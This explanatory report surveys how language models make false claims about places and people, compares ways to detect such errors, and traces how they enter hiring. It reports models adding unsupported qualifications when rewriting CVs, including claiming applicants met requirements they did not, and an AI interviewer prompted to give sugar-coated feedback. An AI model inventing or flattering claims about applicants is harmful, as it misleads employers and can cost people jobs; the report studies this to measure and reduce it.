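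What people write about a place matters as well as how much they write. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, 47% of the stories that models generated about Sub-Saharan Africa depicted hardship, compared with 20% for North America. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave models only the coordinates of locations and their distances to ten landmarks, then asked the models to rate the locations on qualities such as attractiveness. The models gave higher ratings to locations in richer countries. These are biases rather than false claims, and adding more text of the same kind would not remove them.

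### What maps and live search fix

A model with access to a map database doesn't have to remember whether an address exists, its exact coordinates or which roads cross at a junction, but it still has to use this information correctly. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tests this ability with 46,060 questions whose correct answers are calculated from geographic data. Even when given the relevant facts and tools for computation, the best model answered only 65.3% correctly. Models averaged 86% on questions about coordinates but less than 30% on questions about the shapes of areas. Even with perfect map data, a model can still be wrong about whether a route is feasible.

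Live search had mixed effects in the county test. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on non-numerical questions from 52.5% to 56.8%, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. The paper's summary reports a larger gain for Gemini, 13.6 points, but that figure matches the difference from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. On statistics, search raised GPT-4.1's score from 6.2% to 15.5%, the highest of any model, and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged at 12.8%. Gao and colleagues note that search engines index many local sources poorly and that the answers often require combining several of them. The test used 2025 search tools, and current ones may do better.

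Search can also reproduce the regional gap. *Web search in Latin America* found that language models with search draw on news that is less local and less diverse than the news ordinary search engines return. A model may therefore describe a town in Bolivia from foreign reports even when a local newspaper has covered the matter.

Databases and web pages also contain errors. A café that has closed stays on the map until somebody reports it, and a model that consults the map will give directions to it. A model may also give accurate details about the wrong hotel, since a request for a hotel in Newport could match the Welsh city, the town on the Isle of Wight or the resort in Rhode Island. False claims by models can themselves become search results. Until the tour company deleted its article about Weldborough Hot Springs, a search for the springs could have returned it as evidence that they existed.

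Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on map facts. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 49% on a version of their test with an extra option, "cannot determine", but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 64%. The gain may overstate what the model learned about real places, because a single larger model invented the false places for both the training and the test. The small model could have improved partly by learning to recognise the kinds of places the larger model invents.

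### Place errors in business decisions

A business that relies on a false claim about a location may not discover the error for years, if ever, whereas a tourist who looks for an invented hot spring discovers it on arrival.

In property, the risk comes from descriptions of an area. An agent or valuer might ask a model for a district's median income or unemployment rate, and the county test suggests that a closed-book answer would usually be wrong by more than 2%. An insurer is more likely to ask how far a building is from a river or whether it stands inside a flood zone. Models in *MultiGlobeQA* averaged about 61% on such questions of distance and containment, even with the right facts and tools. Mapping software can calculate both directly, so an insurer has little reason to use a language model for them.

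A language model used to check addresses can accept an invented one, which may let a fraudulent application pass. It can also reject a real address because the street is new or appears in few documents, and an honest applicant may then have to prove where they live. Checking a postal database avoids both errors for addresses it lists correctly, but a match does not prove that the applicant lives there.

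## Can a false claim be caught without an answer key?

A postal database serves as an answer key for addresses. No similar list records where every applicant studied or worked, so a company that uses a language model to describe people has to look for errors in other ways. Researchers have developed four main methods: comparing several answers to the same question, searching the web for evidence, reading signals inside the model, and asking the model how confident it is.

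Most of these methods give each claim a score, and researchers usually evaluate the scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

### Asking the same question several times

A model tends to repeat a fact it learned well, whereas its guesses vary. For example, a DeepSeek model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Anyone who saw all three could tell, without knowing the right date, that at least two were wrong.

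Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this idea into a test in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. ChatGPT judged whether each new version supported each sentence in the original passage. A "yes" counted as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score was the average, so a sentence that 18 of the 20 versions failed to support would score 0.9.

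Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method scored 93 out of 100 at picking out those sentences, on a measure that combines precision and recall, but random scores would have earned 73. It scored 67 at picking out the accurate sentences, against 27 for random scores. The passages averaged eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 new versions took about 160 comparisons per passage, although four new versions worked nearly as well.

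Two versions can use different words for the same fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement about meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" form one group. A second language model makes this judgement.
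3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is entropy:

*SE* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*. The simplest version estimates it as the share of answers in that group. Suppose a model answers ten times where an accountant was born, and says Leeds seven times and Hull three times. Then

*SE* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

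A company could ask a model for a person's birthplace ten times and measure how much the answers vary by calculating their entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give about 2.30. The company could treat the birthplace as unreliable if the score is above a cut-off such as 0.5. If some answers are Leeds and others are Hull, the score does not show which is right, and both may be wrong.

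Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. Farquhar and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. It detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the grouping step can cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted this as disagreement and flagged a correct answer.

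The models in both studies are obsolete. More recently, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many resampling methods on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4. Each model wrote 500 biographies and 400 descriptions of things such as mountains and chemical elements, then ten more versions of each. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.73–0.80 on biographies and 0.67–0.72 on the other subjects. These scores are no better than those from 2024, though the tasks differ. A simple method, which checks whether each new version supports a claim, did about as well as any of the complicated ones, and using more than five new versions barely improved the results.

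Turning each claim into a question, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies, worked poorly here, with an AUROC of 0.62–0.65. One biography said Katherine Ryan was an actor. Ryan is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model asked for Ryan's profession can give several correct answers.

Bouchard and colleagues also tried deleting the claims that looked least certain. Removing half the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this would remove about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

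A detector's performance can vary widely from one test to another. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.60 and checks similar to SelfCheckGPT had 0.58, while a combination of 31 signals reached 0.82. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on very small models and found that three of them, including semantic entropy, tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A company therefore needs to test a detector on its own model and its own kind of question.

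Resampling cannot catch an error that a model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of the hallucinations by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, all ten answers were identical, which gives an entropy of zero. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes asking several different models instead. This helps when only one model makes the error, but models trained on the same web pages may share it.

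### Searching for evidence of each claim

A search-based checker compares the answer with outside evidence, so it can catch an error that the model makes consistently. SAFE, Google DeepMind's checker, splits an answer into self-contained claims and has a language model judge each one against search results. It first drops claims irrelevant to the question. It then runs up to five rounds of Google searches on each remaining claim, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). The original system used GPT-3.5, as Bang and colleagues note, so its early results partly reflect the limits of an old model.

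Later systems changed several of these steps. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an objection by Song and colleagues that SAFE's relevance check also throws out many verifiable claims. Their system, VeriScore, tries to extract only verifiable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips some searches when it is confident, but reads longer parts of documents when it does search.

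*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. All the checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1. The last two columns show how often a checker was right when it accepted a claim and what share of the supported claims it accepted.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Accepted claims that were supported | Supported claims that it accepted |
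|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 76% | 41% |
| VeriScore | 53% | 72% | 37% |
| FIRE | 59% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 67% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 86% | 88% |

SAFE and VeriScore judge claims using the short extracts that a search engine returns. They often labelled claims "unsupported" only because the search had found nothing useful, so they rejected most of the claims that were supported. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error, accepting claims when a source merely covered the same topic. DeepFact-Eval reads documents and asks follow-up questions about their details, which makes it slower and more expensive. It cost about $1.16 per claim, or $29 for an answer with 25 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but the share of correct verdicts fell to 76%.

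Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, and it also helped to set the benchmark's answers, because experts revised their verdicts after reading its arguments. The comparison may therefore overstate its performance. Claims in research reports are also harder to check than most dates of employment. Specialists working without help correctly judged only 61% of a hidden set of claims with known answers, even though the claims were in their own fields.

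Search-based checkers can also approve false claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes accepts a statement with several parts when the evidence supports only one of them. Suppose a model writes that a woman worked at a bank until 2015, when the bank dismissed her for fraud. A page that confirms she worked there could lead the checker to accept the accusation too.

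### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small program that uses the numbers a model computes for each token to estimate whether the model is making something up. It can score each detail in an answer separately, unlike the features that mark a name as familiar.

To train such probes, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had several open-weight models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each of these details as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The probe then learned to predict the labels from the model's internal numbers. In its simplest form, it calculates

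*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of numbers for one token at a layer near the end of the model, *w* and *b* are values that the probe learns, and *σ* converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it. The calculation adds almost no cost and can flag a detail as soon as the model writes it.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also makes small adjustments to the model, reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. When Obeso and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine details, the stronger probe caught 72% of the fabricated ones and semantic entropy caught 39%.

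These results depend on imperfect labels. In a check on text with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes reliable enough for practical use. When they made a model stop and abstain whenever the probe's score was too high, they reduced wrong answers meaningfully but also lost about half of the correct ones.

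Probes of this kind mainly detect invented details, so they are worse at catching false connections between real ones. If a model writes that a real applicant attended a real university where they never studied, the claim is false but both names are real. The same problem arises when a model mixes up two real people or places.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest method is to have the model attach a probability to its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. The study measured the results by the Brier score:

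*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives for its answer to question *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed among four options and always gave a probability of 25% would score about 0.19.

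Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, at 0.367. But a good Brier score doesn't prove that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence would score 0.10, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

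A model could hardly have learned the answers to some of the questions, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the better models usually stated a confidence of about 25%, which is correct for a guess among four options. This is encouraging for questions about private people, whose details are often just as inaccessible. However, a recruiter's question is not multiple choice, and a summary of an applicant's career contains many claims.

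Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 102 chart-reading tasks. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had tied for first on ConfidenceBench, but on these tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% and was right only 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also stated 98% and Claude Fable 5 stated 89%, and both were right 97% of the time. A company would need to correct each model's percentages differently before taking them literally.

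Bouchard and colleagues compared ways to catch false claims in biographies written by language models. Having the model state its confidence in each claim worked less well than checking whether new versions of the answer support the claim. Stated confidence worked better than turning claims into questions, and it takes much less computation than either of the other methods.

### Where to set the threshold

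Whichever score a company uses, it has to decide how suspicious a claim must be before somebody checks it. A lower threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, like the best probe, and its scores for true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width. It checks 1,000 claims about job applicants, 50 of them false. The table shows what would happen at three thresholds.

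| Share of true claims flagged | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 35 | about 10 | about 60% |
| 10% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |
| 30% | 45 | 5 | 285 | 14% |

At the middle threshold, a reviewer would check 130 claims to find 35 errors, and another 15 errors would go unflagged. As models improve, a larger share of the flags will be mistaken. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same threshold would catch 14 of them and flag 98 true claims, so only one flag in eight would be correct. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags.

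False alarms also add up within a single summary. If a summary contains 20 true claims and the detector flags each with a probability of 10%, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one. At 1%, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that the flags are independent. At the 10% rate, a company that rejected every applicant with a flagged summary would turn away most of the applicants whose summaries had no errors, so a flag can only be a reason to check.

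### Repeated falsehoods and private people

All four methods can miss a false claim that is common on the web. The model may have learned the claim in training, so it repeats it each time and its stated confidence is high. A search finds pages that support the claim. A probe may also miss it, because its training labels came from web searches.

Giving a model documents can also make resampling less useful. If a search returns an article about the conviction of someone with the same name as an applicant, and that article goes into the prompt each time, the model may attribute the conviction to the applicant in all ten answers because they share a source. Searching again with different terms might expose the error, but only if the results include something about the applicant.

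Private people, by contrast, may have no public record at all. Suppose a model writes that an applicant spent two years at a small accounting firm that closed in 1998. A search will probably find nothing whether the claim is true or invented, so a verdict of "unsupported" is weak evidence that it is false. When Obeso and colleagues trained their probes, they counted details as hallucinated if there was too little information to check them. This makes sense for famous people and court cases, but it could teach a probe to treat obscure true facts as fabrications.

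Resampling can still help in such cases, since a model that is guessing will often give different answers. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model with only an applicant's Welsh surname to go on might answer "Cardiff" every time as the most likely guess. Confirming a private person's degree or former job takes evidence from outside the model and the public web, such as a certificate or a reply from the university.

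### What a buyer can use

Most companies use commercial models through a programming interface, which accepts a prompt and returns text. Three of the four methods work with text alone.

| Method | Works through an ordinary interface? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Yes | About five extra answers and a model to compare them |
| Search | Yes | A search service and a model to judge the results |
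| Probe | No | The model's internal numbers and labelled examples |
| Stated confidence | Yes | An extra instruction in the prompt |

The full version of semantic entropy also uses the probabilities the model gave to its words, which some interfaces do not provide. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers in each group worked about as well.

A company can run a probe on an open-weight model such as Llama because it can see the model's internal numbers on its own computers. For a closed model, only the developer normally has this access. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require it. The closed model's finished text is fed into a small open-weight model, whose internal activity is then checked for signs of hallucination. The choice of open-weight model mattered little, as seven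 models, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, had AUROCs within 2.3 percentage points of one another.

Obeso and colleagues also found that their probes worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true statements. A probe on a small model could therefore flag true statements as false when they concern little-known people whom only the larger model had learned about.

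A vendor's published accuracy may also depend on flaws in the test. *PARALLAX* (2026) criticises HaluEval, a common benchmark, for placing correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, because a detector can then score well by using differences in wording unrelated to whether the model was unsure. Before relying on such a figure, a buyer could ask the vendor to run the detector on a few hundred claims about consenting employees, who can say which are false.

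## How do false claims enter hiring decisions?

Employers can use language models to read CVs, find candidates, research applicants online, write up interviews and explain why one person ranks above another. Each task produces a description of a real person, which a recruiter or another program may rely on instead of the person's own documents.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) reports that more than 95% run background checks and that a growing share use automated systems to process the results. Both figures include older kinds of software, so they don't show how many employers let a language model describe applicants.

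### Reading and rewriting CVs

An application often goes first to an extractor, a program that turns a CV into fields such as employer, job title and dates. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Chinese technology company Alibaba uses, and reports that about 20% of CVs have layouts, such as multiple columns, that break the normal reading order. A program that reads straight across two columns could attach the dates of one job to another employer.

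A language model can also paraphrase or invent text when it copies out a long job description. The Alibaba model therefore returns only line numbers, and ordinary software copies those lines from the CV. The software also discards any job whose employer and title do not appear in the CV. This should keep out invented employers, but a real employer with the wrong dates could still get through. The applicant would notice the mistake only if the application form displays the extracted fields.

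*JobHop v2* (2026) compared five extraction systems and found that reference labels made by people differed from those made by AI agents. The correct answer can therefore be uncertain, which limits how high any system can score.

Summarizing a CV carries more risk than extracting details from it because the model chooses the words. Few studies directly measure how often CV summaries contain false claims. The closest evidence comes from tools that both applicants and recruiters use to rewrite a CV for a particular job.

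Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten fictional CVs for two jobs each, using an ordinary prompt, a prompt that forbade unsupported additions, or an ordinary prompt followed by human correction. Each method produced 60 rewritten CVs. Takano also tried the ordinary prompt on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which produced 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, compared each rewritten CV with the original and with lists of what the applicant had and had not done.

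| Method | CVs with at least one unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per CV |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt forbidding additions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary prompt, then human correction | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5, ordinary prompt | 90.0% | 4.65 |

The original CVs had no names, and with the ordinary prompt the model invented identity details in six of the 60. Each job description included a requirement that the applicant did not meet. Before human correction, 47% of the rewritten CVs claimed that the applicant met it.

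*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) found a similar problem with three models and 25 invented CVs. Without safeguards, the models added between 2.48 and 5.36 detected hallucinations per CV, including technologies that did not fit the dates of the job. Several layers of checks cut this to between 0.04 and 0.24.

These rates probably overstate the risk in summaries, because a model is more likely to add qualifications when it is rewriting a CV to fit a job. Both experiments also used small sets of invented CVs. Still, they show that a model can add false claims even when the prompt contains the correct information. A recruiter could catch such claims in a summary only by comparing it with the CV.

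### Searching for candidates

Recruiters also look for people who have not applied. They give a search tool a list of criteria, and it returns names, often with reasons why each person fits. The people may all be real, but the tool can be wrong about whether they meet the criteria.

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tested four such tools on 119 searches, 30 of them for recruitment. The rate of false positives, meaning people who did not fit the request, ranged from 8.2% for Lessie to 24.6% for Juicebox, though Juicebox's rate was 6.2% on the recruitment searches alone. In one example, a search for senior product managers at financial technology startups in Singapore returned a product manager at a traditional bank.

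The study ranked Lessie first, but Lessie's own team co-wrote it. The paper also dates its tests to January 2025, before some of the models it names were available. The figures are so weak evidence about which tool is best, though they suggest that recruiters should check the results. Recruiters will often discover a false positive when they contact the person, but someone the tool wrongly leaves out will probably never know the search took place.

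### Looking an applicant up online

An employer may give a model a person's name and ask it to describe their career. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this task, developed with headhunters. In one sample question, the model must say what a software developer achieved at a particular company, and the expected answer includes an 18% increase in the click-through rate of a video service. Few employees have achievements like this on the public web, so a model asked for them could easily make them up.

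Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Profiling for Pennies*, 2026) measured the accuracy of tools on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. They gave each tool only a person's name and main affiliation. Human checkers counted a fact as correct if it was true and clearly about the right person.

Without search, none of GPT-4o's facts were correct. With search, 71% were correct, and with search and additional reasoning, 92% were. Most other commercial tools did much worse. Perplexity reached 53% with search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 4% with search and reasoning. But when the researchers built their own research agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93% of its facts were correct. The surrounding software can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, so an employer cannot infer a product's accuracy from the model it uses.

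The agent listed about 96 facts per person, so even at 93% accuracy each profile contained about seven errors. Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found only 15 facts, but all of them were correct.

Newer models may do better, but most job applicants would be harder to research than these scientists, whom the researchers chose because academics leave a detailed public record. Applicants could spot an error in their own profile at once, but an employer has no practical reason to show it to them.

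### Writing up interviews

Some companies use a language model both to interview candidates and to report on them. *Zara* (Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, 2025) describes an AI interviewer that the recruitment company micro1 runs on GPT-4o. It writes reports on candidates' skills, which human recruiters then review. Candidates who do well join a pool for future employers, along with their reports, so a false claim in a report could reach employers the candidate has not yet applied to.

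Unsuccessful candidates can ask for feedback, and 10.7% did so after 4,820 interviews over three days. The model is prompted to write this feedback in "sugar-coated language" and always to assume that the candidate has experience. The feedback therefore differs from the report, and a candidate could not rely on it to learn what the report got wrong.

Yazdani and colleagues give satisfaction scores but no error rate for the reports. The nearest measurement is in *PolyInterview* (2026), which tested a tool for practising interviews. Ten experts rated how faithfully the tool had polished users' answers and gave it an average of 2.75 out of 5, because some of the polished answers added unsupported context. They rated only four examples, too few to give an error rate. A recruiter could check interview notes against a recording, but that would take up much of the time the notes were supposed to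 save.

An earlier error can also affect the interview. Takano points out that if a rewritten CV includes an invented certificate, the next tool may generate questions about it, and the feedback may then be written as if the certificate were real.

### Explaining a match

Ranking tools increasingly give reasons along with a score. A reason such as "lacks the required certificate" is a factual claim about the applicant and the job. It is false if the applicant has the certificate or the job doesn't require it.

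*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates applicants on eight criteria, including skills, seniority and certificates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini rated a large set of past applications, and a smaller model trained on those ratings now serves recruiters. The developers added a separate check for whether a job requires a certificate, because the system could otherwise mark applicants down for lacking one the job didn't require.

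When GPT-5.2 mini rated 5,000 pairs of CVs and jobs five times each, all five ratings agreed in 87–99% of cases, depending on the point being rated. Agreement with recruiters is a better test, because consistent ratings can still be wrong. GPT-5.2 mini matched 99.7% of the 927 ratings that recruiters confirmed or corrected, and a smaller model matched 95.8%. On seniority, the smaller model matched only 72%.

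Recruiters saw the smaller model's rating before recording their own, which may have influenced them, and they recorded ratings for only about one in seven of the candidates they reviewed. But they overruled the smaller model 39 times, and in at least 36 of those cases GPT-5.2 mini had given the same answer as the recruiter. Deference to the smaller model's rating therefore does not fully explain why recruiters agreed with GPT-5.2 mini.

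A correct comparison can still rest on a false CV. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that some systems use language models to fill gaps in sparse CVs, which can create "false biographical evidence". An explanation that cites an invented qualification would match the altered CV, so a recruiter would have to check the applicant's original to find the error.

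### How many applicants would have an error?

Small error rates affect many people when one model describes thousands of applicants. Suppose a model writes 10,000 profiles with 20 claims each, and every claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The share of profiles with at least one false claim is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

That is about 1,800 people. The profiles contain 200,000 claims, of which about 2,000 are false. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a start date that is wrong by a month. If one in 50 were serious enough to keep somebody from getting an interview, about 40 people would miss one.

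A 1% error rate is optimistic for online research. GPT-4o with search and reasoning gave about nine facts per person, and nearly 8% of those facts were wrong. If the errors were independent, about half of the profiles would contain at least one error.

Real errors are not independent. When a model confuses an applicant with somebody else, it may get the employer, degree and dates wrong together. The 2,000 false claims could all fall in 100 profiles that describe the wrong person entirely, or they could be spread over 2,000 profiles with one error each. The share of affected applicants could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and the 18% estimate, based on independent errors, is near the top of that range.

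The risk also differs between applicants. Suppose the model gets 0.2% of claims wrong for the better-documented half of the applicants and 1.8% wrong for the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, and about 17% of all profiles contain an error, but the share is 4% in the first group and 30% in the second. An employer who tested the model mainly on well-known people would badly underestimate the errors among everyone else.

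Finally, a single mistake can affect many applicants. If a model wrongly states that a college lost its accreditation, the claim may appear in the profile of every applicant who studied there.

### Applying to many employers

When employers share a stored profile of each applicant, false claims affect fewer people, but those affected have no employer with an accurate description. Suppose each applicant applies to ten employers, and each profile has an 18% chance of containing an error. If every employer receives a separate profile and the errors are independent, about 86% of applicants will have a false claim in at least one profile, but almost nobody will have one in all ten. If the employers all buy the same stored profile, 82% of applicants will have no errors, and the other 18% will have the same false claim at every employer.

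Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An employer who uses a second model to check the first will therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the two models' errors were independent.

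Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If they had all used one model, they would have picked the same people, and 75% of applicants would have received no interviews.

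Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. Similar rankings also helped some applicants in a later simulation, in which each employer hired one person. Those who received offers tended to get more of them and could take a job they preferred. The experiment measured ratings rather than false statements, so it does not show how often several employers would receive the same invented fact. But the multiple-choice results suggest that this would happen more often than by chance.

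Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real hiring. They studied about 4 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the applicants who applied for ten jobs, 4% received a negative recommendation for every one, more than chance would produce. The researchers estimated that an applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

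The pymetrics system, which scored people on online games and did not use language models, reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. A stored profile containing a false claim could likewise be reused when that person applies for other jobs.

### False statements and biased rankings

Biased rankings and false statements are separate problems. In the pymetrics data, 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm put Black applicants at a substantial disadvantage by US employment standards. The algorithm made no claims about anyone's career. Conversely, a model that treats every group equally on average can still falsely state that an applicant was fired.

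An employer can detect a false statement by checking it against the facts about one person, but detecting bias requires comparing outcomes across many people, so an individual applicant can rarely prove bias alone. The two problems can also overlap, because a group with fewer public records may suffer more false claims. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concerns a further risk, that language models share the same biases and so exclude some groups from the whole market more often than others.

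The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring, Mobley v. Workday, is about discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Workday's screening tools had violated California's employment discrimination law. A victory for the applicants would not establish a right to correct a false statement in a profile.

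### People and background checks also make mistakes

Human recruiters also misread CVs, and conventional background checks contain errors. In Takano's experiment, the human reviewer had a complete list of each applicant's real qualifications but still left 41% of the unsupported claims in place. The reviewer removed every invented identity but missed nearly half of the plausible new claims, and approved one CV without correcting it. The reviewer was Takano, so these figures describe one person's work. A busy recruiter without such a list might well do worse.

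On the other hand, the human experts in *Profiling for Pennies* made no errors when they researched people online. The two results are compatible because the experts collected facts from sources, while Takano had to find errors in fluent text written by a model. People may be better at collecting facts than at checking a model's text, yet employers often propose such checks as a safeguard.

Conventional background checks can also do serious harm. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a US lawsuit over a report that allegedly listed the same criminal charges twice. The woman in the report was told the same day that she had to leave. One lawsuit cannot establish an error rate, so it does not show whether conventional checks or language models are more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to check the same applicants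 with both methods and compare the results with original records.

An algorithm's mistake may reach more employers than a recruiter's. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that one recruiter's mistake usually loses an applicant one job, although some of those companies may have used algorithms too. However, background check companies have long sold reports on the same people to many employers, and US law gives applicants some protection against errors in those reports.

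### The right to see and correct a report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers background checks as well as credit reports. A company that compiles these reports must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A false statement does not break this rule if the company took reasonable care.

The act also gives applicants a chance to find errors. An employer must disclose that it may obtain a report and get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must send them a copy and a description of their rights. If the applicant disputes something, the reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate free of charge, and it must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. The requirement to delete unverifiable information would be especially useful against claims invented by a language model, such as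 a job that never existed, because nobody could verify them.

These rules apply only if the company is a "consumer reporting agency", broadly one that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI is testing whether a company that sells AI hiring software fits that description. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it in a California state court in January 2026, and it later moved to federal court.

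According to the complaint, Eightfold gathers data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells candidate-ranking tools to large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among its customers. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes the applicants' claim that Eightfold secretly produced files on candidates and scored their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the software allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human had reviewed their applications.

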